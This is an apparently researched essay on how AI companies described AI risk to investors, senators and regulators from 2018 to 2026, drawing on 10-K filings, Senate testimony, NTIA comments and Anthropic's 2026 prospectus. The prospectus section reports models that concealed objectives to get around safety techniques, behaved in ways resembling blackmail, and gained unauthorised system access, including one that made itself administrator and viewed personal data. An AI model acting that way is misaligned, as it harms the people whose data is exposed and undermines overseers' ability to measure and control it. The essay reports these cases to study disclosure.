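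Companies often disclose more than they must to avoid the legal consequences of leaving something out. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that incomplete reports can lead to lawsuits, SEC penalties and even criminal charges. In the 2024 fiscal year, the SEC took 583 enforcement actions and obtained $8.2 billion in financial remedies. A 1995 law also encourages disclosure by protecting many of a company's forecasts from lawsuits if the company publishes meaningful warnings alongside them.

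In most risk factors, a heading says that a hazard could cause the company a loss, and the text below lists many forms of that hazard. In its report for the year to June 2018, for example, Microsoft began one with a heading that cyberattacks and security flaws "could lead to reduced revenue, increased costs, liability claims" and other losses. General wording appeals to companies because it covers events that nobody foresaw.

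A company risks being sued if it tells investors that something "could" happen when it already has. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for describing misuse of its users' data as a possibility when it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused some. Since then, lawyers have had a stronger reason to report actual incidents as well as possible ones.

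### Microsoft and Alphabet, 2018 to 2024

Microsoft similarly warned investors that problems with AI "may result in reputational harm or liability", in a heading quoted in Business Insider's *Microsoft warns investors that its artificial intelligence tech could go awry*. According to CRN's *Microsoft Warns That Artificial Intelligence, Trade Policies May Present Risks To Business*, the company had never before discussed AI in such detail among its risks. It listed flawed algorithms, biased data, controversial data practices that "could impair the acceptance of AI solutions", and AI products that prove controversial because of their impact on human rights, privacy or employment.

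Microsoft was more specific about hacking than about AI. It gave hacking about two pages in the same report and named Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors that had become public in January 2018. In the AI paragraph, it wrote that algorithms "may be flawed" but named no incident, although in 2016 it had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within a day because users had got it to post racist messages.

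Alphabet (2018) included one sentence about AI in its risk factors for that year, warning that products using AI "can raise new or exacerbate existing ethical, technological, legal, and other challenges", which might hurt its brands, demand and revenues. The sentence appears in a risk factor about competition, between warnings that rivals may innovate faster and that Alphabet's own innovations may not suit its users. The day before the filing, Sundar Pichai had partly credited machine learning for a 22% rise in quarterly revenue. AI had become important enough to the advertising business for ordinary problems with it to count as material.

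Alphabet also rewrote other warnings in the same report. CPO Magazine noted that its new language on privacy was detailed, while earlier reports had used vague boilerplate meant to protect the company from investors' lawsuits. In 2018, a strict European privacy law had taken effect and Google employees had protested the company's Pentagon contract. A general review of risk factors in a difficult year would explain the AI sentence at least as well as a new fear of AI would.

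After ChatGPT came out, both companies wrote more about AI risk. In its July 2023 report, Microsoft added warnings that AI might produce offensive or illegal content, that new European legislation might create liability, and that poor development practices could lead to incidents that harm individuals, customers or society. The last warning was the closest Microsoft came to describing catastrophic risk in a 10-K in these years, but it was broad enough to cover anything from a libellous chatbot to a failed power grid. The report named OpenAI as a partner that developed some of Microsoft's AI. Microsoft filed it three weeks after OpenAI had warned of human extinction on its website. A year later, Microsoft kept most of its wording on AI risk.

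In its 10-K for 2023, Alphabet wrote that it was expanding its investment in AI "across the entire company". It warned that its plans might depend on the price and supply of other firms' equipment, and that competitors might develop better or cheaper AI. These warnings are mostly about having too little AI or paying too much for it. Alphabet also kept the sentence from 2018 in later reports, with small changes. It changed "can raise" to "raise" when describing the challenges from new products, and added "regulatory" to the list of challenges. The list did not include tens of thousands of deaths, which Google DeepMind's researchers had discussed in their May 2023 paper on extreme risks.

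### Meta and Nvidia

Meta's report for 2023 included a separate risk factor about AI, which opened with the possibility that the company's AI projects might not succeed. In its report for 2024, quoted by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, Meta offered "no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products or services". It also said it might lack "insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties" that use its AI.

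That admission describes a real drawback of letting anyone download a model. Lawyers may have written it, which would explain why it is less reassuring than Zuckerberg's open letter of July 2024.

In its report for the year to January 2024, Nvidia also warned about AI that proves controversial because of its impact on human rights, privacy or employment. Microsoft had given the same three examples in the same order in 2018. Nvidia's wording looks like the borrowing that the SEC complained about in 2020.

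Nvidia warned shareholders that it could lose money if concern over the misuse of AI led governments to restrict the chips that developers use to train language models. The United States had already limited exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, so the risk to sales was real. A few months before the warning, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had dismissed the public's fear of AI by comparing the AI behind a robot to a microwave oven.

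### Thirty thousand annual reports

The passages above are selections from long documents, and four companies are a small sample. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies, covering 2020 to 2024. They looked for terms such as "machine learning", "deepfake" and "AGI" and found about 110,000 matches. They checked 385 of these by hand, and only two had nothing to do with AI.

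The share of companies naming AI among their risks rose from 4% to 43%, with nearly all of the increase coming after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The share grew sevenfold between the reports for 2022 and those for 2024. Much of the increase came from companies that do not build AI, including banks and property firms. In the reports for 2024, 26% of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the section describing their business, while 7% mentioned it in that section but not as a risk.

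The researchers suggest that the SEC may have contributed to this gap. Its chair had repeatedly warned companies against "AI-washing", or exaggerating their use of AI, and the agency had fined some that did. A company could therefore be penalized for overstating its use of AI in one section, but gain some protection by disclosing the risks of AI in another. Lawyers responding to these incentives could have produced much of the rise even if no executive had changed their mind about the technology.

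To find out what the warnings were about, two researchers read sentences from the 2024 reports of 50 companies. These were the ten largest US technology companies, 20 companies chosen at random, and 20 that had named AI as a risk for the first time without describing it as part of their business. After the researchers removed headings and vague mentions, 444 sentences remained. They sorted these into risks to the company (legal, competitive and reputational) and "societal" risks such as fraud, bias and unreliable systems. A sentence could belong to more than one group. The average number per report was as follows:

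| Companies | Legal | Competitive | Reputational | Societal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest technology companies | 17 | 11 | 2 | 8 |
| Random sample | 8 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Newly naming AI as a risk | 9 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

None of the 444 sentences concerned dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities such as deception or self-copying that could help an AI system cause mass harm. The researchers' detailed breakdown also has no entry for AI that pursues its own goals. The sample included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

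Two features of the method limit this finding. The classification puts cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm in a single category. Many companies mentioned a risk in this category, usually hacking, so the count can't show whether any of them had mass deaths in mind. The search also looked for its terms one sentence at a time, so it would have missed Microsoft's 2018 sentence about biased data, which contains none of them. The researchers did read neighbouring sentences when they needed context. But a company could hardly write about human extinction at length without using a term like "artificial intelligence" somewhere in the passage.

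When the large technology companies wrote about societal risks, they tended to blame other people's faulty data or customers who might misuse their models, and rarely mentioned their own part in building the models. They had a legal reason to do so. Many businesses face the risk that criminals will abuse their products, but a company that says its product may act against its makers' wishes is describing a defect. Fear of liability would therefore lead companies to mention loss of control less often than misuse in these reports, whatever their executives believed.

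Earlier research on climate change and cybersecurity found that companies often played down a new risk until regulators demanded more disclosure. If AI follows the same pattern, public companies' silence about dangerous capabilities in 2024 was a normal early stage.

Saeri and colleagues read public documents of every kind, including companies' pages on ethics and governance, which helps to test whether companies omit AI risks only from their 10-Ks. They sampled the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 picked at random from the next 900, and estimated that 62% (plus or minus eight percentage points) of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none of 24 AI risks in documents collected in early 2026. Many of these companies produce oil or sell food and have little to say about AI.

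Of the 100 largest companies, four acknowledged dangerous capabilities and two acknowledged misalignment, so the 15% figure for misalignment among general-purpose developers represents only two of 13 companies. Large listed companies rarely used this language even in text that securities law did not govern, so the legal nature of the 10-K can't fully explain its absence there.

The 62% who acknowledged nothing and the 43% who named AI as a risk are compatible, even apart from the difference in samples, because the two studies defined risk differently. A company that wrote only that a rival might build better AI would count as naming a risk in the study of 10-Ks. Saeri and colleagues would not have counted it, because they were looking for harms to people and society. They also found no correlation between how many companies acknowledged a risk and how severe a panel of 272 experts expected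 it to be. No company in the top 100 acknowledged that competition might lead AI developers to release unsafe systems, which the experts ranked among the most severe risks.

### The companies that did not file

OpenAI and Anthropic filed no 10-Ks in these years, so every sample of these annual reports leaves out the developers most likely to have written about extinction. A researcher who found no catastrophic warnings in thousands of 10-Ks could draw conclusions about listed companies, but not about whether AI developers in general kept such fears from their investors.

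OpenAI warned its private investors on its website that they might lose their money, that they would be wise to think of an investment as a donation, and that it was hard to know what role money would play once AGI existed. The warning doesn't mention extinction, but this language is unusual for a company, and it suggests that an OpenAI 10-K would have stood out next to Microsoft's.

Alphabet is a better case for separating the effect of the document from the effect of which companies file, because it files annual reports and Demis Hassabis, the head of its subsidiary DeepMind, signed the extinction statement in May 2023. Alphabet's lawyers could draw on that statement and DeepMind's research when they prepared the next annual report, but they wrote about competitors and equipment. Differences between companies that file and those that don't can't explain that choice.

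Alphabet's silence about extinction in its 10-K is weak evidence that Hassabis was insincere. Hassabis did not certify the filing. Pichai and the chief financial officer did, on behalf of a company that still made most of its money from advertising. Pichai may have thought the danger less likely than Hassabis did, or he may equally have shared the fear and accepted advice that it was too uncertain to be material.

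### Anthropic's prospectus

The selection problem eased in October 2026, when Anthropic published its S-1, the registration document that US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote of concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". These concerns apply to systems without enough safeguards and oversight, particularly systems that are misused, weaponised or copied, or that operate with a high degree of autonomy. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledged such concern "within our organization".

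Anthropic also explained how the danger could harm shareholders. If any advanced AI caused a serious accident, even a competitor's, the public might turn against the industry and governments might impose sweeping rules. The company warned that a catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. It thus described an extraordinary danger in the usual form of a risk factor, by linking a hazard to a loss for the business. Other companies could have described the danger this way in earlier years.

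Much of the rest concerned Anthropic's own systems. Its models wrote a growing share of its code and did some of its safety research, so misaligned behaviour in one model could damage the training of the next. The models had also become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic wrote that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company also disclosed behaviour resembling blackmail, as well as four models that had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. In one case, a model found a password, made itself an administrator and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

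Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus, compared with 38 of the more than 250 pages in the filing by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. SpaceX, which also sells AI, warned that the "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode of its chatbot Grok might produce explicit or abusive material and lead to lawsuits. Musk has called AI a threat to humanity for over a decade, yet Mills describes Anthropic as the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes in a prospectus. SpaceX's lawyers evidently did not think the law required an AI developer to write about extinction.

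The length of the risk sections is less informative, because modern ones are long. Mills puts Anthropic's at 69,800 words, more than four times the 15,600 in Meta's when it went public in 2012, but the one from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, ran to 50,400. Most of Anthropic's pages dealt with matters such as computing costs, large customers and a dispute with the Pentagon.

### Sincerity or a lawyer's caution

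The prospectus counts against the version of the marketing explanation in which Anthropic talked about extinction only to impress customers and recruits. If that had been its only reason, it might have dropped the subject in a document that carries legal liability. Before the filing, The State of AI, a commentary site, argued that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" until then, but that officers and directors would now have to sign an account of it.

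In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the decade. The same week, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the company's lawyers would deal with such fears. By the end of the month, a draft of Anthropic's prospectus included a warning about existential risk, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported. A careful lawyer would have wanted the warning in any case, because leaving it out after Hubinger's remarks would have given any disappointed investor an obvious complaint.

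The law on initial public offerings gives companies even more reason to be cautious. Investors who sue over a false or incomplete registration statement do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and the 1995 protection for forecasts does not apply. Hardly anyone sues over a warning that turns out to be unnecessary. Anthropic therefore had little to lose by including the sentence, whether or not its executives believed it, which makes it weak evidence that they did. The account of blackmail and break-ins has a similar legal explanation, since describing these things as mere possibilities would have been misleading.

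A better test of Anthropic's sincerity is what it told investors it would give up for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), who takes extinction risk seriously, read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and found it too mild. He complained that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as a routine problem, and plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic would not slow down at the frontier unless the rest of the industry did, and it expected to lose to rivals unless its AI learned to build better AI. If he is right, Anthropic described AI risk in more alarming terms on its blog than in its prospectus, as the other companies had.

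A prospectus also has to sell shares, so its softer wording does not prove that the blog was insincere. Investors did not seem to mind the warnings that remained. They bought $81 billion of stock, and the price closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Anyone likely to buy had already heard Anthropic's leaders talk about extinction, so this does not show how investors would have reacted if the warning had been new to them.

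Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contained little about the risks to everyone else and proposed a second prospectus for the public. The omission follows from securities law, which is concerned with harm to shareholders.

The filing shows that a company that uses catastrophic language elsewhere can also use it in a document for investors. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would have told shareholders in 2023, before its models had broken into anyone's computers and before so many of its staff had spoken out. The same wording may also become less informative. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* presents it as a precedent for other AI companies that go public. If their lawyers copy it, "existential risks to humanity" could become as routine in a prospectus as warnings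 about flawed algorithms and biased data.

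## The extinction statement and the policy submissions of 2023

In May 2023, Dario Amodei and three of his Anthropic co-founders signed a public statement about extinction, more than three years before the company warned investors about existential risk. That year, companies released powerful new models, governments asked how to regulate them, and executives gave some of their starkest warnings. The order of events matters because the rival explanations of those warnings predict that different events triggered them.

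| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 March | Anthropic publishes "Core Views on AI Safety" |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute calls for a six-month pause in training |
| 13 April | NTIA, a US government agency, asks for comments on AI accountability |
| 1 May | Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google becomes public |
| 16 May | Altman testifies to the Senate |
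| 22 to 25 May | OpenAI proposes an international authority, Microsoft publishes its blueprint and Google DeepMind its paper on extreme risks |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 12 June | Deadline for comments to NTIA |
| 5 July | OpenAI warns of extinction in its Superalignment post |
| 21 July | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
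| 25 July | Amodei testifies to the Senate |
| 26 July | Four companies found the Frontier Model Forum |
| 19 September | Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 27 October | Companies publish safety policies for the British summit |

Most of the warnings came after GPT-4, but so did most of the government's questions. NTIA asked for comments on AI a month before Altman testified, and the senators had invited him to testify. The companies therefore didn't start that spring's discussion in Washington, although their products had prompted it. Something happened almost every week from mid-May to late July, so nearly any explanation of a statement can be supported by an event within two weeks of it. Comparing what the same people told different audiences is more informative than the dates alone, which explain little.

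### Altman before the Senate

On 16 May Altman testified under oath to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and a critic of AI companies, also testified. Hendrix (2023) published *Transcript*, a quickly prepared record of the hearing, the same day.

Altman said in his opening statement that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical" as models became more powerful. He gave the fullest version of his plan when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms:

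- A new agency would license any project above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away.
- Safety standards would require tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape "into the wild".
- Independent experts would check models against those standards.

The difficulty is where to set the threshold. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest measure was the computing power that goes into a model, but that the threshold would have to change as programmers found more efficient methods. He preferred to define it by what a model can do. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he named the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and to help create new biological agents. He did not mention self-copying this time, so a law based on those two examples might not have covered a model that escapes on its own.

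Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for systems approaching AGI, not for existing models. He also wanted to avoid burdening start-ups, researchers and open-source projects. "The regulatory pressure should be on us, it should be on Google," he said. He named rules that only a company like OpenAI could afford to follow as one danger of creating an agency. Marcus named regulatory capture as another, and critics later raised that objection to Altman's own proposal.

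Senator Dick Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them". Montgomery asked only for rules on particular uses of AI, not on the technology itself, and assured the senators that "these systems are within our control today". When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the country needed an AI agency, she said, "I don't think so," and he replied that he did not understand how she could say that. Under gentler questioning from Senator Cory Booker, she later agreed that she could envision the need for one. An agency was clearly popular in the room, which gave Altman a reason to ask for one whether or not he feared AI or wanted to burden his competitors.

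Altman said much less about the danger that would justify the agency. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, read out the sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's existence from Altman's 2015 post. Blumenthal suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on" jobs, called that effect his own biggest nightmare, and asked Altman what his was.

The senator had misread Altman's post, which was about machines that might wipe people out. But Altman answered about jobs, saying he expected GPT-4 to automate some of them entirely and to create better ones. He called it "a tool, not a creature" and said people have a great deal of control over it. He did not name a nightmare or correct the senator. In *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, a set of notes from the day, a viewer remarked that Altman had let the misreading stand.

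Marcus told Blumenthal that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal let Altman answer again. Altman said he feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

There are innocent reasons for this vagueness. Blumenthal had raised jobs in the same question, each senator had seven minutes, and correcting a chairman in public is awkward. There is also a tactical reason, since senators who hear that a product might kill everyone may prefer a ban to a licence. Altman apparently chose milder words for the Senate than for the public. He and his co-founders published their post on existential risk six days after the hearing, and he signed the extinction statement eight days after that.

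As Lovely said, Altman did not mention extinction at the hearing, but he did touch on the subject. Kennedy had asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might, on purpose or by accident, use AI "to kill all of us". Altman did not dispute this hypothesis, and he tied his proposed safety standards to it, giving AI copying itself as the example. A senator who knew the field would have recognised this as a reference to loss of control, but others might have taken it for a technical detail.

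Near the end of the hearing, Altman agreed that it had been right to focus on current risks, and asked for time to discuss the risks of more capable systems. Marcus then told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically" to someone sitting next to him. Altman's demeanour is weak evidence of what he believed, although Marcus had little reason to flatter him.

Altman's later testimony is harder to reconcile with his 2023 licensing proposal. Fortune (2025) reported that he returned to the Senate two years later and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". He also said that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, according to the Future of Life Institute. He had already listed slowing American industry as a peril in 2023. But a licence is a form of government approval, and by 2025 the models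 were closer to the kind he had wanted licensed. He may have changed his mind about the danger or the remedy, or adjusted to a Senate that now worried more about China.

### Who signed the extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety published its statement on 30 May with more than 350 signatures, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. The center confirmed them through email or personal contact, as it explained in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. The best-known signatories at the five companies were as follows:

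| Company | Signatories |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive; Ilya Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba, co-founders; Adam D'Angelo, board member |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, chief executive; Shane Legg, co-founder; Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Daniela Amodei, president; Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, co-founders |
| Microsoft | Kevin Scott, chief technology officer; Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer |
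| Meta | None among its leaders |

Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not sign. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) pointed out that Yann LeCun didn't sign either, although Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, did. Scott and Horvitz, who signed, presumably knew as much about Microsoft's technology as Nadella did, so knowledge can't easily explain who signed there. The chief executives who signed ran private companies or a subsidiary, while Pichai, Nadella and Zuckerberg answered directly to public shareholders.

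Leaders of other large firms were mostly cautious. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* recounts that Apple's Tim Cook, asked about extinction on television that June, called for regulation and did not address the question. Eric Schmidt, who had left Google by then, spoke of existential risk that May, but he defined it as "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed", which is usually called catastrophic risk. He was thinking more of people misusing AI than of AI escaping control.

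Two of the signatories had changed their tone since 2016. That year, Olah found most discussion of AI risks too speculative, and Horvitz described fears about AI to the Senate without saying whether he shared them. In 2023 both signed the extinction statement. Olah had moved from Google to Anthropic in the meantime.

Only individuals signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. It lists Hassabis and Amodei as "AI Scientists" and Altman among "Other Notable Figures", each with a job title. None of the five companies is known to have adopted the statement as official policy. OpenAI and Anthropic came closest in practice, because both used the language of existential risk in their own documents that year. Two senior Microsoft executives endorsed the statement weeks before Nadella dismissed worries about AGI.

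The center wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. The statement got so many signatures partly because it included no cause, no probability and no remedy beyond making the risk a global priority. People could sign it whether they feared terrorists using AI or machines escaping control, and whether they wanted to license AI, ban it or leave it unregulated.

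The March pause letter was much more specific than the extinction statement. The Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed the letter, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not. When Senator Josh Hawley asked Altman about it in May, Altman said that "the frame of the letter is wrong" because audits and safety standards mattered more than a fixed pause. He asked what companies would do when the six months ended.

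Altman also told Hawley that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. His refusal to pause shows that the heads of the leading laboratories would endorse a general warning but not a specific limit on their work. It does not show that he put money before safety, because by his account a pause would have affected OpenAI little in the short run. The senators did not press for a limit either. Blumenthal thought that foreign adversaries would keep going, and Booker said, "Nobody's pausing." Marcus had signed the letter to draw attention to the problem, but he agreed with Booker that a pause was unrealistic.

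### What companies told NTIA

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, was preparing a report on how to hold AI developers accountable. Its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) asked how anyone could provide assurance that AI systems were "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy". The request was about audits and tests, so companies could answer it fully without discussing extinction. Comments were due 13 days after the extinction statement, and NTIA (2023) reported receiving about 1,447.

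OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) mostly describes what the company already did, such as publishing reports on the risks of its new systems and having outsiders try to make them misbehave before release. The nearest thing to a warning about loss of control is half a sentence. OpenAI wrote that risks would grow with models' abilities, particularly if a user was malicious or "if the model is not properly aligned with human values". The comment does not use the words "extinction", "existential" or "catastrophic", but OpenAI warned of human extinction on its own website 23 days later.

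OpenAI repeated Altman's main request, supporting registration and licensing for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that people can adapt to many tasks. Under its proposal, a developer might need a licence to create a model likely to be more capable than those "previously shown to be safe". On this wording, a competitor might not have needed a licence to match a model already shown to be safe. OpenAI compared the proposal to licensing in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, and suggested that licensing the providers of computing power could help with enforcement. It also acknowledged that many questions about the design remained open.

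Anthropic wrote more about AI systems acting on their own. Its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) listed deception and autonomy among the critical risks of advanced AI. The company wanted tests of whether a model could upload itself to the internet and earn an income, design weapons or launch cyberattacks. Since November 2022 it had worked with the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to assess whether its own model could "survive and spread", that is, copy itself and acquire resources. The submission to the government did mention "existential risks from AI", but only in passing, when it described the center's work to detect them.

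Anthropic also explained why such tests are hard to run. Auditors need to be able to train a model, because it can often do new things after a little further training on a particular task, and they may miss these abilities if they only use it as ordinary customers do. But giving them the model's weights, the numbers that a developer obtains by training it, would make theft easier. Anthropic was building a service through which the center could train the model without holding a copy. It admitted that auditors still relied heavily on the laboratories' own staff, which created a conflict of interest.

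Anthropic proposed registration and testing rather than licences. Developers would register large training runs confidentially with their own government before starting them, and outsiders would have to test models before release. A developer whose model exceeded a set level of risk without sufficient safeguards would have to halt deployment and notify regulators. Anthropic suggested 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the individual steps of arithmetic in training, as a provisional threshold for registration. It regarded computing power as a stopgap until officials could measure dangerous abilities directly. In October, President Biden's executive order on AI used the same number in its reporting requirement, though that does not prove that officials took it from Anthropic.

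Anthropic's public summary, *Charting a path to AI accountability*, was slightly softer than its submission. It changed the heading "Require pre-registration for large AI training runs" to "Establish pre-registration" and omitted the remark about existential risk. The post was much shorter and linked to the full text, so the company may only have been cutting for length. Still, the difference is a small exception to the idea that companies speak more plainly to the public than to officials.

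Google opposed the agency that Altman wanted. Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023) quotes Google's preference for a "hub-and-spoke approach", in which a central body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would advise each industry's existing regulators. Google contrasted this with a "Department of AI" and argued that AI would raise distinct issues in fields such as finance and health care. Its approach makes sense for a program that wrongly refuses a loan, because a banking regulator already deals with loans. It works less well for a model that copies itself across the internet, because no industry regulator is responsible for that. Google's proposal therefore suited present harms better than loss of control, even though the head of its AI laboratory had just signed the extinction statement.

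Microsoft also responded to NTIA, as Torres reported in *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI Respond to Biden's Call for AI Accountability*. In a list of commitments a month later, Microsoft (2023) promised to keep high-risk models "within human control" and to support a licensing regime for highly capable models. In September its president, Smith (2023), told the Senate that federal law should require "safety brakes" for such models in critical infrastructure, repeating a proposal from Microsoft's May blueprint. Microsoft agreed with its partner OpenAI on licensing and disagreed with Google.

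In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested one version of the common worry that companies can use such submissions to overwhelm officials with technical evidence nobody else has. They studied 2,664 comments sent in response to 40 federal requests about AI, using a language model to extract the citations and checking its output against a sample they had labelled by hand. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The finding makes it unlikely that companies overwhelm officials through public comments alone. The study did not cover private meetings, and Blumenthal and Booker both mentioned having met Altman before he testified.

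### Anthropic's first public positions

Anthropic had said little in public before 2023. It announced itself in May 2021 with $124 million in funding, and for almost two years it mostly published research. It trained a first version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

Anthropic's essay "Core Views on AI Safety" argued that AI might have an enormous impact within a decade and that nobody knew how to make very powerful systems reliably behave well. It did not claim to know how hard this problem was, and considered three possibilities. If the problem was easy, existing methods would be nearly enough and the main dangers would come from misuse. If it was moderately hard, catastrophe was plausible but could be prevented with a great deal of work. If it was close to impossible, Anthropic's task would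 be to show this and help persuade the world to stop building such systems. Anthropic opened Claude to customers six days after publishing the essay, on the day OpenAI released GPT-4.

Anthropic also had to explain why a company with these fears was building such systems. It told NTIA that safety research requires large models, "which are qualitatively different from smaller models". Some behaviour may appear only in large models, and a laboratory without one would have to rely on others to study it. But the argument also supports the business of selling large models, so it can't show whether the belief or the business came first. The decision to hold Claude back is better evidence of belief, because Anthropic gave up a chance to be first with a popular chatbot, though nobody knew in mid-2022 how valuable that chance would be.

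Amodei testified on 25 July to the subcommittee that had heard Altman ten weeks earlier. He warned that AI could enable people to create biological weapons within two to three years, as the Future of Life Institute notes. He was extrapolating from six months of work with biosecurity experts, who had found that models could supply some of the knowledge that is hard to get from textbooks and search engines, though incompletely and unreliably. He asked for tighter security from chip factories to finished models, a system of testing and auditing for powerful new models, and money for NIST to develop better measurements.

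Unlike Altman, Amodei also told the senators that people might find it increasingly hard to control AI systems as these gained autonomy, and that at the extreme a powerful enough system might threaten humanity as a whole. The audience can't explain this difference, because both men addressed the same committee, but the date might. By July, hundreds of experts had signed the extinction statement, and two of them, Bengio and Stuart Russell, were testifying next to Amodei. Even so, he gave most of his attention to biological weapons, a risk he thought was both severe and near.

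In September Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A chess program would be at level 1. Claude was at level 2, where models show early signs of dangerous abilities but offer little that a search engine does not. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a low level of ability to act autonomously. Anthropic had not yet defined level 4. The policy covered both misuse and models that cause destruction against their designers' intentions. Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities.

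This was the kind of limit that the leaders of the laboratories had declined in March, but the pause letter called for work to stop on a fixed date, whatever the models could do, while Anthropic would stop only if its own tests showed a danger for which it was unprepared. A company that makes such a promise risks falling behind only if its tests find such a danger, but it also writes the tests and can revise the policy. The policy had some effect in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or similar weapons. That was close to the date Amodei had given the Senate, though Anthropic itself made the judgement.

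### Promises in July and policies in October

On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House to test models before release, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and help people recognise AI-generated content. The tests were to cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, bias and whether models could copy themselves. Meta accepted a joint text that included self-copying while its leaders dismissed fears of an AI takeover. The wording probably didn't trouble them much, since a company can test for something it considers very unlikely.

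The commitments also required little of the companies in other ways. They applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, there was no penalty for breaking them, and several described things the companies already did. Microsoft went further than the joint text and endorsed licensing. Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared standards, although they disagreed about whether the government should license them. Meta joined the forum in 2024.

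The British government then asked leading developers to publish their policies in nine areas before its AI Safety Summit in November. One area was "responsible capability scaling", which means tying the development of more capable models to tests and safeguards. The request gave every company the same headings, as the White House questionnaire had in 2016, but the British headings were based on the assumption that growing capability could itself be dangerous.

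Each company's answer still reflected its habits. Microsoft (2023) organized its reply around NIST's AI risk management framework and committed to "responsible development and deployment of increasingly capable AI systems", including frontier models. Google DeepMind (2023) described evaluations and a Responsible AI Council that would oversee its work, and wrote about benefits for education and the climate. Anthropic could point to its new scaling policy, and OpenAI wrote about both misuse and superintelligence.

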